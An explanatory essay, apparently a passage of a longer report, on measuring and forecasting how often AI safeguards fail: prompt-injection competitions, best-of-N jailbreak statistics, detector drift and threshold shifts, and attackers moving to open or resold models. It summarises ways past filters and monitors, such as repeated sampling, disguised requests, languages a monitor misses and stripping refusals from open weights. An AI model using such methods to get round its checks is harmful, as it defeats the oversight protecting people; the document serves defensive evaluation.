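Large competitions produce the same contrast. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into AI agents. Gray Swan, the company that ran it, had repeated it several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 0.5% of attempts. Yet participants got it to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours (35%) at least once.

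The failure rate also depends on whether successes are divided by attempts or by submissions. Participants could try an attack and watch the result before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Across all models, 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier and larger competition, with about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 3%. All 22 models in that competition failed on every behaviour that participants targeted.

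### Attempts that depend on one another

The formula for repeated attempts is only a rough guide, because real attempts are neither equally likely to succeed nor independent.

Some requests are much easier to get past a safeguard than others, so the average success rate per attempt doesn't determine how many requests will eventually succeed. Suppose the average is 1%. If every request has that chance, about 63% will succeed within 100 attempts. But if one request in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none, only about 10% will succeed, however many attempts the attacker makes.

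Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this spread in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that each request has its own chance of being broken on any one attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then falls roughly as N^(−b), where b depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If 40% are unbroken after 100 attempts and b = 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. If all requests were equally hard to break, only 0.01% would be.

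Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, for three attacks on two models. Their method was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler forecast, which assumed that each request's true success rate equaled its observed rate, was off by 12 points. It was usually too low, because it assumed that a request that had failed 100 times would never succeed. They also found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so which attack is stronger may depend on how many attempts the attacker makes.

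However, this success doesn't show that the rate would hold in other settings. Feng and colleagues stress that their fitted numbers describe one set of requests under one combination of attacker, model and judge. Their attack also samples each attempt separately from an unchanging process, unlike a person who learns from each refusal.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, much as Littlewood and colleagues had suggested might happen with a large population of attackers. But for several models the success rate rose sharply at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and reused it. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several tasks and models with only small changes. Each of the first four came entirely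 from a single participant. The measured rates therefore depended partly on whether a few of the 464 participants chose to enter.

Defenders can also make attempts depend on one another. If an attacker plans 100 attempts, a developer that monitors accounts may suspend the user after the tenth suspicious request, which prevents the other 90 unless the attacker opens a new account. Tests that allow unlimited tries leave this out. Dziemian and colleagues went further and asked companies to switch off their additional filters so they could study the models themselves, which means their rates don't measure how a complete service would perform.

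### Rare experts and common amateurs

A developer might reply that few real attackers resemble the ones in these studies. Most people who misuse a chatbot presumably copy something they found online and give up if it doesn't work. On this view, a test against the strongest attackers measures a rare threat, and the failure rate for typical attackers is more useful.

Measured failure rates can differ widely even when everybody uses the same attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack on the open model Mistral 7B with 36 different settings. An attacker who picked a setting at random would succeed on 16% of requests on average, one who knew the best setting would succeed on 81%, and one who tried all 36 would succeed on every request. Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish all three figures, because attack papers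 usually give results for only the best setting or a small selection.

A made-up example shows why a developer needs to measure more than the worst case. Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse a service in a quarter. Ten are experts who succeed 90% of the time, and the other 9,990 are amateurs who use familiar methods and succeed 5% of the time. The developer then adds a filter that cuts the amateurs' success rate to 0.1% but doesn't hinder the experts. The expected number of people who succeed falls from about 509 to 19. A test against experts alone would miss this improvement, because their success rate would be 90% both before and after the change.

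For harms such as routine scams, spam and harassment, the developer should care about that improvement. Each success does limited damage, but many people are willing to try, so the total is what matters. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, concluding that filters can still be useful against "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", although all four filters they tested failed against adaptive attacks.

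When even one success is too many, as with serious help with a biological weapon, the same filter achieves little in the example, because at least one of the ten experts is almost certain to succeed with or without it. For such harms, the developer needs to know whether the most capable attacker it might plausibly face can get through.

Very few people are likely to have the skill to jailbreak a model, the laboratory skills to build a weapon and the wish to build one, which strengthens the objection about rarity. But someone who wants to build a weapon doesn't need to be skilled at jailbreaks if an expert has published a universal one. Automated attackers could also make up for a lack of skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) models the success rate of attacks as a function of the difference in general ability between the attacking AI model and its target.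 If that relationship holds, an amateur with a strong enough model may succeed more often than their own skill would allow.

Prompt injection falls between these cases. Each incident may do limited harm, which is a reason to use an average, but one attacker can place the same text where thousands of agents will read it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break. An attacker who practises in private can discard the failed attempts and release only an attack that works. The 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 includes failed attempts, so it could greatly understate how often the released attack would succeed.

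The rate for typical attackers is also hard to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test can give a meaningful rate for ordinary use if its harmful requests come from real conversations with the deployed system. A competition doesn't provide such a rate, because its participants volunteer and want prizes. Dziemian and colleagues caution that their figures are not real-world attack frequencies, partly because participants could see much more of the agent's situation than a real attacker usually would. A developer's records come closer to ordinary use, but they tend to miss successful attempts.

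## Does a failure rate hold for the next month or the next model?

A developer that manages to measure how often ordinary attackers get past its filter in one month will want to use that figure to plan for the next month, and later for the next model. AI companies hold the best data for checking whether such figures last, but for privacy reasons outside researchers can't test their methods on users' prompts. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled a substitute from public sources, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023.

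### Nine months of new jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues trained a small language model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks in prompts. They then ran it unchanged on the following nine months, at a setting that wrongly flagged about 0.1% of harmless prompts. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end.

Even when the detector misses a jailbreak, the model behind it may still refuse to answer. The researchers found that 43% of the jailbreaks missed by an updated version of their detector had not produced a harmful answer.

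Weekly retraining prevented most of the decline. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained its successor on those labels, which nobody checked after the first month. The retrained detector still missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, as few as when people labelled every prompt, and it did no worse in the last month.

This could only work because jailbreaks changed slowly. If a detector mislabels new jailbreaks, the next detector is trained on those mistakes. That seems to have happened when the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a 1% false alarm rate, the self-trained detector then missed 2.5% of jailbreaks, while a detector they never retrained missed 2.0%.

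The 0.3% describes a routine for updating detectors rather than any single detector, since the researchers replaced the detector every week. The rate for the routine lasted much better than the rate for a fixed version. A developer with a steady update schedule might do better to forecast the failure rate under that schedule, much as some statistical methods keep updating the forecast itself.

This evidence has serious limits. The data are from 2023, when people wrote most jailbreaks by hand for much weaker models. Piet and colleagues included only universal jailbreaks that fit in a single message, and they assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The drift they measured therefore comes from changes in which jailbreaks are popular, partly because developers block the old ones. Attackers who targeted this detector, like those in Nasr and colleagues'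 experiments, would presumably have made it fail much sooner.

Retraining also did little against entirely new methods. When the researchers tried two kinds of automated attack that were not in their data, the retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar jump in failures for LlamaGuard, a widely used filter. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain language. When the researchers disguised the same requests in three ways that were not in its training data, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%, so the most effective disguise raised its failure rate from 28% to 88%.

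Such a jump may not last long. Yang and colleagues found that LlamaGuard typically needed four updates to reach its best blocking rate against a new attack, and that a filter they designed for the purpose needed two. But someone has to notice the attack before the filter can be updated. To help with this, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that tests whether a suspicious prompt can make a model answer other harmful requests, rather than examining the prompt's wording. It caught 51% of one of the two new kinds of attack and 79% of the other, and its performance didn't decline over the ten months. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

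The order of the data matters in all such tests. If Piet and colleagues had shuffled their ten months of data before dividing it into training and test sets, the detector would have trained on December's jailbreaks before being tested on March's, and the results would not have shown the drift. Malware researchers had already run into this problem, and their work is a useful comparison because malware writers also change their programs to escape detection. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *TESSERACT* that published scores for Android malware detectors were too high, partly because researchers had trained the detectors on apps newer than some of those in the test. They retested such detectors in date order, on about 129,000 apps from three years, and found that performance decayed over time. A developer who tests a new filter on a random sample of last year's attacks makes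 the same mistake, and will get a failure rate that is too low for next month.

### How a sharing site spreads a technique

Most of the jailbreaks in this dataset come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks in 2023 and voted on whether they worked. The site listed the most popular ones first. A newcomer could copy the top entry, add a harmful request and try it on a chatbot without knowing why it worked.

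Piet and colleagues couldn't see who used which jailbreak, so they simulated the usage. They used 188 archived copies of the site to reconstruct how the votes for 76 prompts changed over the year. They then drew ten attempts for each day from two imaginary groups. Novices choose a jailbreak in proportion to its total votes, because popular ones are easy to find. Experienced users follow the latest discussions and choose in proportion to how fast a jailbreak is gaining votes. At any time in this simulation, a few jailbreaks account for much of the traffic, and newer ones later displace them.

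When most people copy jailbreaks from others, the failure rate depends heavily on whether the filter catches the most popular ones. Suppose a filter misses 0.2% of attempts. One person then invents a jailbreak that the filter always misses and posts it on a popular website. Once that jailbreak makes up 5% of all attempts, the failure rate is about 5.2%, nearly the rate that the unchanged detector reached after nine months.

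The simulation also weakens the evidence that jailbreaks drift slowly. It supplied 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks, all based on those 76 prompts. Vote totals build up over time, so the simulated novices keep using old prompts with many votes long after real users may have found that they no longer work. The real mix of attacks may therefore have changed faster than the simulated one.

### Alarm thresholds and harmless traffic

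A failure rate can change even if attackers do nothing new. Most detectors give each prompt a score and flag it when the score exceeds a threshold. A very low threshold would block too many harmless prompts, so developers usually run the detector on a collection of harmless prompts and choose the threshold that flags an acceptable share of them, such as 5%.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector's threshold keeps its false-alarm rate when the harmless prompts change. They tried five detectors on four small open models, setting the thresholds on a tidy collection of instructions and then switching to prompts real people had typed into chatbots. The false-alarm rate of one detector, MTK, rose from the intended 5% to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model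 exceeded 5%. The researchers had set each threshold on only 200 prompts, so they expected some to miss the target by chance, but most of the rates were too high for chance to explain.

A developer who gets several times as many false alarms as planned would probably raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through. With Llama 2, MTK missed an average of 3.5% of attack prompts at the original threshold and 43.0% after the researchers reset the threshold on real prompts. Both tests used the same 12 kinds of attack.

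For some attacks, a small change in the threshold greatly changed how many were caught. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, MTK caught 11.4% of one kind of attack on Llama 2. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. If a service's harmless traffic changed slightly, perhaps because it gained customers in a new country, and the developer adjusted the threshold to keep false alarms steady, the failure rate against this attack could rise from almost zero to nearly 90%.

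These results come from older models, and the attackers in the study submitted only published jailbreaks. A developer can also avoid much of the problem by setting thresholds on its own traffic. A threshold set on one collection of real prompts worked better on the other real collection than a threshold set on the tidy collection did, though not perfectly. Even so, a developer that wants to apply a failure rate to a later month or model has to monitor its ordinary users as well as its attackers.

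### A sudden rise in Japan

Counts of reported computer break-ins can change abruptly. The table shows how many reports of data breaches through unauthorised access Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received in 2026, according to its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The last column gives daily averages calculated from those figures.

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
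|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

At the end of September, an analyst could already see the count rising. An analyst who assumed the same percentage increase in October as in September would have forecast a little over 200 reports for the first 16 days of October. The regulator received about four times as many.

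The regulator counts only breaches, not attempts, so the fivefold rise between September and October doesn't show that attacks became more likely to succeed. Attackers may have made five times as many attempts with the same success rate. A company that had measured how well its defences resist an attack could then still rely on the measurement, and would only need to prepare for more attacks. If attackers had found better methods instead, the measurement would be out of date. The counts are equally consistent with either explanation, or with a mixture.

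The number of reports per successful attack can change too. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, points out that many companies use the same cloud services, so one attack on a provider can affect a lot of them. A company and the contractor it hired to handle its data may both report the same incident. On 13 November, attackers broke into the marketing service KARTE, and data leaked from about 2,200 companies, according to the Jiji Press report *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, this one attack would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

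Attackers may also have deliberately moved towards such services, which would multiply reports even if the number of successful attacks stayed constant. Jiji cites a survey by MM Research Institute, a private firm, which found fewer than ten breaches a month at business cloud providers until the summer and 52 in November.

Nobody has established how much AI contributed to the rise, though many people suspect it did. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office says attackers may have used AI to investigate targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Even if AI did help, the counts can't show whether the attackers had to get past a model's safeguards or used a model that had none.

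### An operating system that improved with age

Some security counts have been far more regular. The best-known example concerns OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. In their 2006 study *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter asked whether software gets safer with age, like wine, or goes off, like milk. They used the project's archive to find out when each of 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, had entered the code.

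Of these, 87 were already present in the version the study began with. Reports of those old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models that reliability engineers use to predict a program's failures as they find and repair its faults. Only one both fitted the data and predicted the next report acceptably well. According to this model, people were reporting an old vulnerability about every 20 days at the start and about every 42 days at the end.

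The improvement was slow. People took more than two and a half years to report half of the 87. The fitted curve also flattens with time, so if it continued to hold, the rate would take roughly 14 more years to halve again. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the data to 2020. They confirmed that OpenBSD had become more secure with age and found the same for the web browser Firefox.

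So a record of discovered weaknesses can sometimes support a forecast even though people were actively looking for them, but this doesn't hold for all software. In the earlier *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because, if such a careful project had shown no improvement, less careful ones presumably wouldn't have either. They also didn't know how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill. Reports may have become rarer because the remaining vulnerabilities were harder to find, or because researchers had lost interest in old code. Littlewood and colleagues had tried to solve this same problem by measuring effort instead of time.

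The data also count vulnerabilities rather than breaches. Each vulnerability appears once, however many computers attackers used it to break into, so the count can decline smoothly while the number of breaches rises and falls sharply.

The OpenBSD rate was probably predictable because so much of the system stayed the same. At least 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged since the first. The old code contained a limited number of mistakes, and each repair removed one, usually without affecting the others.

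New code was much less predictable. Within four years of release, people reported about 21 vulnerabilities per million lines of code added or changed in version 2.4, but none in the code added or changed in version 2.8, which came out about two years later. The amount of new code was also a poor predictor of the number of vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter suspect that version 2.4 did badly partly because it introduced security features, which attract people looking for weaknesses. For an AI developer, the comparison suggests that a falling rate of new jailbreaks for an established model is little help in predicting the rate for a newly trained one.

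### Two models, six months apart

The effort needed to jailbreak an AI model can vary greatly from one model to the next. For the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would make two leading systems answer requests about misusing biology. On the older system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the other, released six months later, the testers had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long. The finished jailbreaks had similar success rates, 98% and 89%.

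Anyone who used the first result to predict the second would have been far too pessimistic. But the institute doesn't name the two systems or say that the same developer made both, so the comparison may not show how one company's safeguards improved. The comparison also covers only two tests, in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse.

The institute found gaps of similar size in other comparisons. For one model, developing a universal jailbreak took ten minutes for requests outside biology and five hours for requests about biology. For the same kind of request, the time differed by a factor of about ten between two recent models from different companies. A developer that applied a result from one of these cases to another could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, in either direction.

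A developer also can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks on them succeeded in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much work the company had put into them, and on whether it had chosen to use its best ones on that model. A developer can therefore predict its next model's failure rate better than outsiders can, because it knows what it has decided to do for that model. But its prediction should rest mainly on those decisions, and only weakly on the last model's failure rate.

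### Why each change resets the count

In the engineers' 3/n rule, n counts only tests of the system being judged. When the developer trains a new model, n for that model is zero. The new model may have learned to refuse different wordings of a request than the old one did, and the old tests don't show how it would respond. The calculation for replaced software showed that confidence that the new system is no worse is a poor substitute for testing it.

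New filters and small patches raise the same problem, because a patch that blocks one attack can let others through. Tehabsim and colleagues demonstrated this with MTK, a detector that judges a prompt partly by comparing it with stored harmful and harmless examples. On Llama 3, MTK missed nearly all attacks of one kind. The researchers replaced some of the stored examples with attacks of that kind and reset the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%. MTK then caught every attack of that kind, but its average catch rate for the other 11 kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

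On Mistral, another small model, the same repair cut MTK's catch rate for the other attacks from 47.2% to 9.5%. It also made MTK worse at catching the attack that the repair was meant to stop. Repairing a detector that has learned from examples can change its decision on any prompt, whereas a repair to OpenBSD changes only a few lines of the program.

Frequent updates greatly increase the number of tests needed to check every version. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains every day. To show a failure rate below 0.1% for each version separately, it would need 3,000 new tests a day, or about 270,000 in a quarter. It could automatically rerun its collection of old attacks, which takes little effort and would expose the kind of damage the repair did on Mistral. But the developer has probably trained the new version on many of those attacks, so passing them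 is weak evidence of how it will handle the attacks people try next.

Developers will keep changing their filters. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large model is slow and costly, so its built-in refusals may lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers can update a separate detector every week, and its failure rate would rise if they didn't.

Companies that release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have the opposite problem. Anyone can download and run the model, and its developer can't patch copies that people already have. The AI Security Institute adds that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any filters. The system stays the same, as the engineers' formula requires, but every jailbreak people discover will keep working on it, so its past failure rate is more likely to be a minimum for the future than an average.

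### What a new model can inherit

Some evidence can still apply after a change of model if part of the system stays the same. Suppose the developer recorded which safeguard stopped each of its 3,000 test attacks. A filter on users' prompts blocked 2,940, and the model refused the other 60. If the developer puts a new model behind the same filter, and that model complies with everything that reaches it, only about 2% of such attacks would succeed, or 2.5% if we allow for chance in the sample. This ceiling is much higher than the old one of 0.1%, but the developer can calculate it without testing the new model.

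The developer can re-establish the old ceiling by retesting only the 60 prompts that got past the filter, because the filter would block the other 2,940 again. If the new model refuses all 60, the new combination has also passed 3,000 tests. Without a record of which safeguard had stopped each attack, the developer would have to run all 3,000 again.

A filter's old test results carry over to a new model only if the filter reads the prompt alone and always judges it the same way. A filter on the model's answers gets different text to judge when the model changes, so its old results are less informative.

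Reusing a filter also preserves its gaps, so attackers who already know a way past it have less work to do on the new model. Similarly, two models that learned to refuse from the same examples will probably refuse many of the same requests, but they may also be vulnerable to the same attacks. Some attacks in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe worked on several models with only small changes.

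Even if the filter hasn't changed, the 60 retests cover only the methods in the old tests, and a new model can make new methods worthwhile. The AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a language that the monitoring model doesn't understand. If the old model didn't understand the language either, attackers had no reason to try this, so it would rarely appear in the developer's records. A more capable model may understand it, and the filter would then be weaker in practice than its record suggests.

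## What happens to attack rates when one target gets harder?

An attacker who can't get harmful help from one AI model can try another. When a target becomes harder, some offenders switch to a different target, place, time or method, which criminologists call displacement. The developer of the harder model then sees fewer attempts and breaches, but can't tell from its records whether the attackers who stopped have given up or gone elsewhere.

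### A thousand attackers and two models

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse model A in a quarter, and 10% of them succeed. The developer then strengthens A's safeguards, and 800 of the attackers move to model B, which is easier to break. Half of them succeed there. The other 200 stay with A, and 1% of them succeed.

| | Attackers on A | Successes on A | Attackers on B | Successes on B | Total successes |
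|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| After | 200 | 2 | 800 | 400 | 402 |

The developer of A correctly records two breaches instead of 100 and a failure rate per attacker of 1% instead of 10%, but the total number of successful attacks has quadrupled.

Whether total harm rises depends on how much B helps attackers. If B is a much weaker model and a success on it is worth a tenth of a success on A, the 400 successes on B count as 40. Adding the 2 remaining successes on A gives a weighted harm of 42, down from 100. Harm stays the same if a success on B is worth 98/400 of a success on A, or just under a quarter. If it is worth more than that, strengthening A has increased the harm.

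The example also assumes that nobody gives up. If only 196 of the 800 went on to B and the rest gave up, there would be 98 successes on B and two on A, the same total as before. So even if B were as helpful as A, the stronger safeguards would reduce the number of successes if more than about three quarters of the people who left A gave up.

B's developer also has trouble forecasting breaches. It went from none to 400 in a quarter without changing anything, and it could not have predicted the increase from its own history because a decision at another company caused it.

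### Who leaves and who stays

Casual attackers are probably the first to leave, since they have put little work into A and may not need anything that only A can provide. The remaining attackers are then more skilled or determined on average, so the failure rates before and after the change are hard to compare.

In the next example, the developer's improvement halves every attacker's chance of success, and 700 of the 800 casual attackers leave.

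| | Attackers before | Success rate before | Attackers after | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 800 | 5% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Skilled | 200 | 30% | 200 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 300 | 10.8% |

The overall rate has gone up slightly, even though the safeguards are twice as good against everybody. A developer who looked only at that rate might conclude that the improvement had failed and remove it.

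To avoid this mistake, the developer can have the same testers attack both the old version and the new one. Any difference in the results then comes from the safeguards or from chance, as long as the testers don't carry over what they learned from one version to the other. But this comparison doesn't show which attackers will attack next quarter.

Selection can also lower A's failure rate. A skilled attacker can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, where no company monitors the conversation. If skilled attackers leave first, A's remaining attackers are amateurs, and its failure rate falls by more than the safeguards alone would have lowered it.

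There is little data on who is attacking. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analysed 832 banned accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the website AI Productivity, the share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% over the study period. The rise could mean that casual attackers were leaving, but it could also mean that the same people were doing more dangerous things with better models, or that Anthropic's investigators had become better at finding the worst cases.

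Anthropic favours the idea that AI is making attackers more capable. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If this is right, a developer can't easily tell from its logs whether skilled attackers have replaced casual ones, because a beginner with good software may look like an expert.

### Cheap open models and resold access

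In November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers used software, meant for testing defences, that lets an AI model carry out much of an attack by itself. The officials wrote that attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a model's API, the interface through which other programs use the model, without the developer's permission.

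The officials observed only that attackers were using open models and resold access. This is consistent with the move from A to B, but we can only infer that these attackers used to work with well-protected models and left because the safeguards improved. The NCSC's account includes no counts of which models attackers used before and after September, and no record of any group moving from one model to another.

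Other explanations fit equally well. Open models may have become good enough to be worth using, or attackers may have chosen them because they are cheap. Many of the attackers may be newcomers who never used anything else. The timing does little to distinguish these explanations. In September, when Martin (2026) wrote *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, software makers were already issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. GLM-5.3, a capable open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also new that month, so attacks might have increased because B improved, with no change in A.

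The evidence that weak safeguards matter to attackers is somewhat better. The security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that leave decisions to AI agents. Some of these groups use older open models, and CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said of those models that "the safeguards are easy to overcome". He explained that if a model refuses, an attacker can start a new session and try again, which works well enough for many groups. But Loui was explaining why these models are sufficient for attackers, and he didn't say that the groups had tried better-protected ones first.

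Tests confirm that models can differ as much as in the example. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on the Claude models that had safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, and a fixed set of simple attacks provides little evidence about what an adaptive attacker could do to Claude. But it is the relevant comparison for somebody who knows only simple techniques. The cost of breaking a model also varies about a hundredfold, which gives attackers a good reason to compare models before choosing one.

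By one estimate, an attacker who switches from the best closed models to an open one loses not much more than half a year of progress. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the open model GLM-5.3 scored about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for two slightly older open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute has since reported, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, performs comparably to Anthropic's June 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5, on three simulated networks.

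A lag in months doesn't convert directly into the weight in the example, because the weight depends on what the attacker wants to do. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the NCSC officials as saying that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks was new. For break-ins of that kind, a model from half a year ago may be as useful as the latest one, so the weight could be close to one, while it would be close to zero for an attack that requires the newest models. By this reasoning, strengthening the best model's safeguards helps most against the most ambitious attackers and may do very little about routine ones.

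The resellers' customers, however, apparently want to keep using the leading commercial models. Researchers at the security company Sophos saw sellers on underground markets offering keys to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A key is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. A Google security report reposted by traeai likewise describes attackers looking for anonymous, premium access to models. Buying a key changes how an attacker reaches the model and may get them past an identity check or a ban, but the model is the same and can still refuse.

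Such a change can make a developer's records misleading even if no attackers give up. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an AI key from a company's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the developer measures misuse by counting suspicious accounts, it will miss an attacker who switches to stolen keys, because those keys belong to legitimate customers, until somebody notices the misuse.

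Anthropic's report also contains a result that is consistent with displacement but doesn't prove it. The cases it describes, from December 2025 to August 2026, involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The investigators found no malicious use of the more capable Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation, in which somebody trains another model on a model's answers without permission. Anthropic says the more capable models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to help with harmful hacking. Attackers may have avoided them for that reason. However, Anthropic initially gave its first Mythos model only to selected organisations, so most attackers couldn't have used it then, and the investigators can report only the misuse they found. They also selected notable cases, which they say are not typical.

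The same report is evidence that not all skilled attackers have moved to open models. Anthropic judged that one of the groups using Claude was a Russian espionage operation whose targets included Ukrainian and European government bodies. Its operators could presumably have run an open model instead.

### Hijackers after 1973

Researchers have much longer records of terrorism than of AI misuse. In January 1973, American airports began to screen passengers with metal detectors, a change that came close to a natural experiment. In *Assessing the Impact of Terrorist-Thwarting Policies*, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) examined quarterly counts of hijackings from 1968 to 1988. They estimated that domestic hijackings in the United States immediately fell by about 5.6 a quarter, from an average of about 6.7.

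Enders and Sandler then looked at what terrorists did instead, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each type in a quarter depends on the numbers of every type in recent quarters. They added variables that switch on when a new policy begins. After metal detectors were introduced, hijackings should fall and other attacks should stay the same if the detectors only stopped hijackings, but some other attacks should rise if terrorists switched to them.

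After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Similarly, Enders and Sandler found that when the United States strengthened its embassies, attacks on embassies became rarer and assassinations more common. An analyst who had forecast kidnappings from the record up to 1972 would have guessed too low, even though nobody had made kidnapping easier.

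The evidence suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. The researchers counted incidents rather than following individual terrorists, so they couldn't show that people who would have hijacked an aircraft took hostages on the ground instead. Other things changed at about the same time. In February 1973, for instance, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, which removed a favourite refuge for them. A count of incidents also doesn't show whether total harm rose or fell, since a kidnapping and a hijacking endanger very different numbers of people.

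Good studies of this kind are rare. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism for *Are Counter-Terrorism Strategies Effective?* and found only seven with even moderately rigorous evaluations of a policy.

### Crime that doesn't move

Criminologists have evaluated far more security measures, and their results are more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) covers 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, such as better locks, lighting or cameras. Many evaluators had checked for more than one kind of displacement, so the review includes 574 observations. There were signs of displacement in 26% of them. In 27% there were signs of the opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In these cases crime also fell in places or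 at times that the measure didn't cover, perhaps because offenders didn't know where the protection ended.

For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the change in crime in the protected area with the change in surrounding areas. When crime moved, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the decrease in the protected area, so the measure still prevented crime overall. In the two-model example, by contrast, the increase on B is about four times the decrease on A.

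A figure of 26% means that the evaluators saw some displacement, however small, in 26% of comparisons, not that 26% of offenders went elsewhere. The evaluators may also have missed some displacement, because they had data only for certain places and crimes. For example, a burglar who turned to fraud would not appear in the burglary figures for the next street.

The results may apply only partly to AI. Offenders often stay put because moving takes time and adds risk. A burglar, for example, would have to work in unfamiliar streets, whereas somebody who wants to try another chatbot can do so in a few minutes. But many crimes are impulsive, and some misuse of AI presumably is too. A person who asks for something harmful on a whim may well drop the idea after a refusal. The casual attackers who all move to B in the example may therefore be the most likely to give up.

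Car theft offers a closer comparison, because a thief who finds one car locked can walk to the next. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1976), Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues compared the effects of steering locks in two countries. West Germany required them on all cars, and car theft fell and stayed lower. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. In London, new cars fell from about a fifth of stolen vehicles in 1969 to about a twentieth in 1973, but thieves turned to older cars, and total thefts didn't fall.

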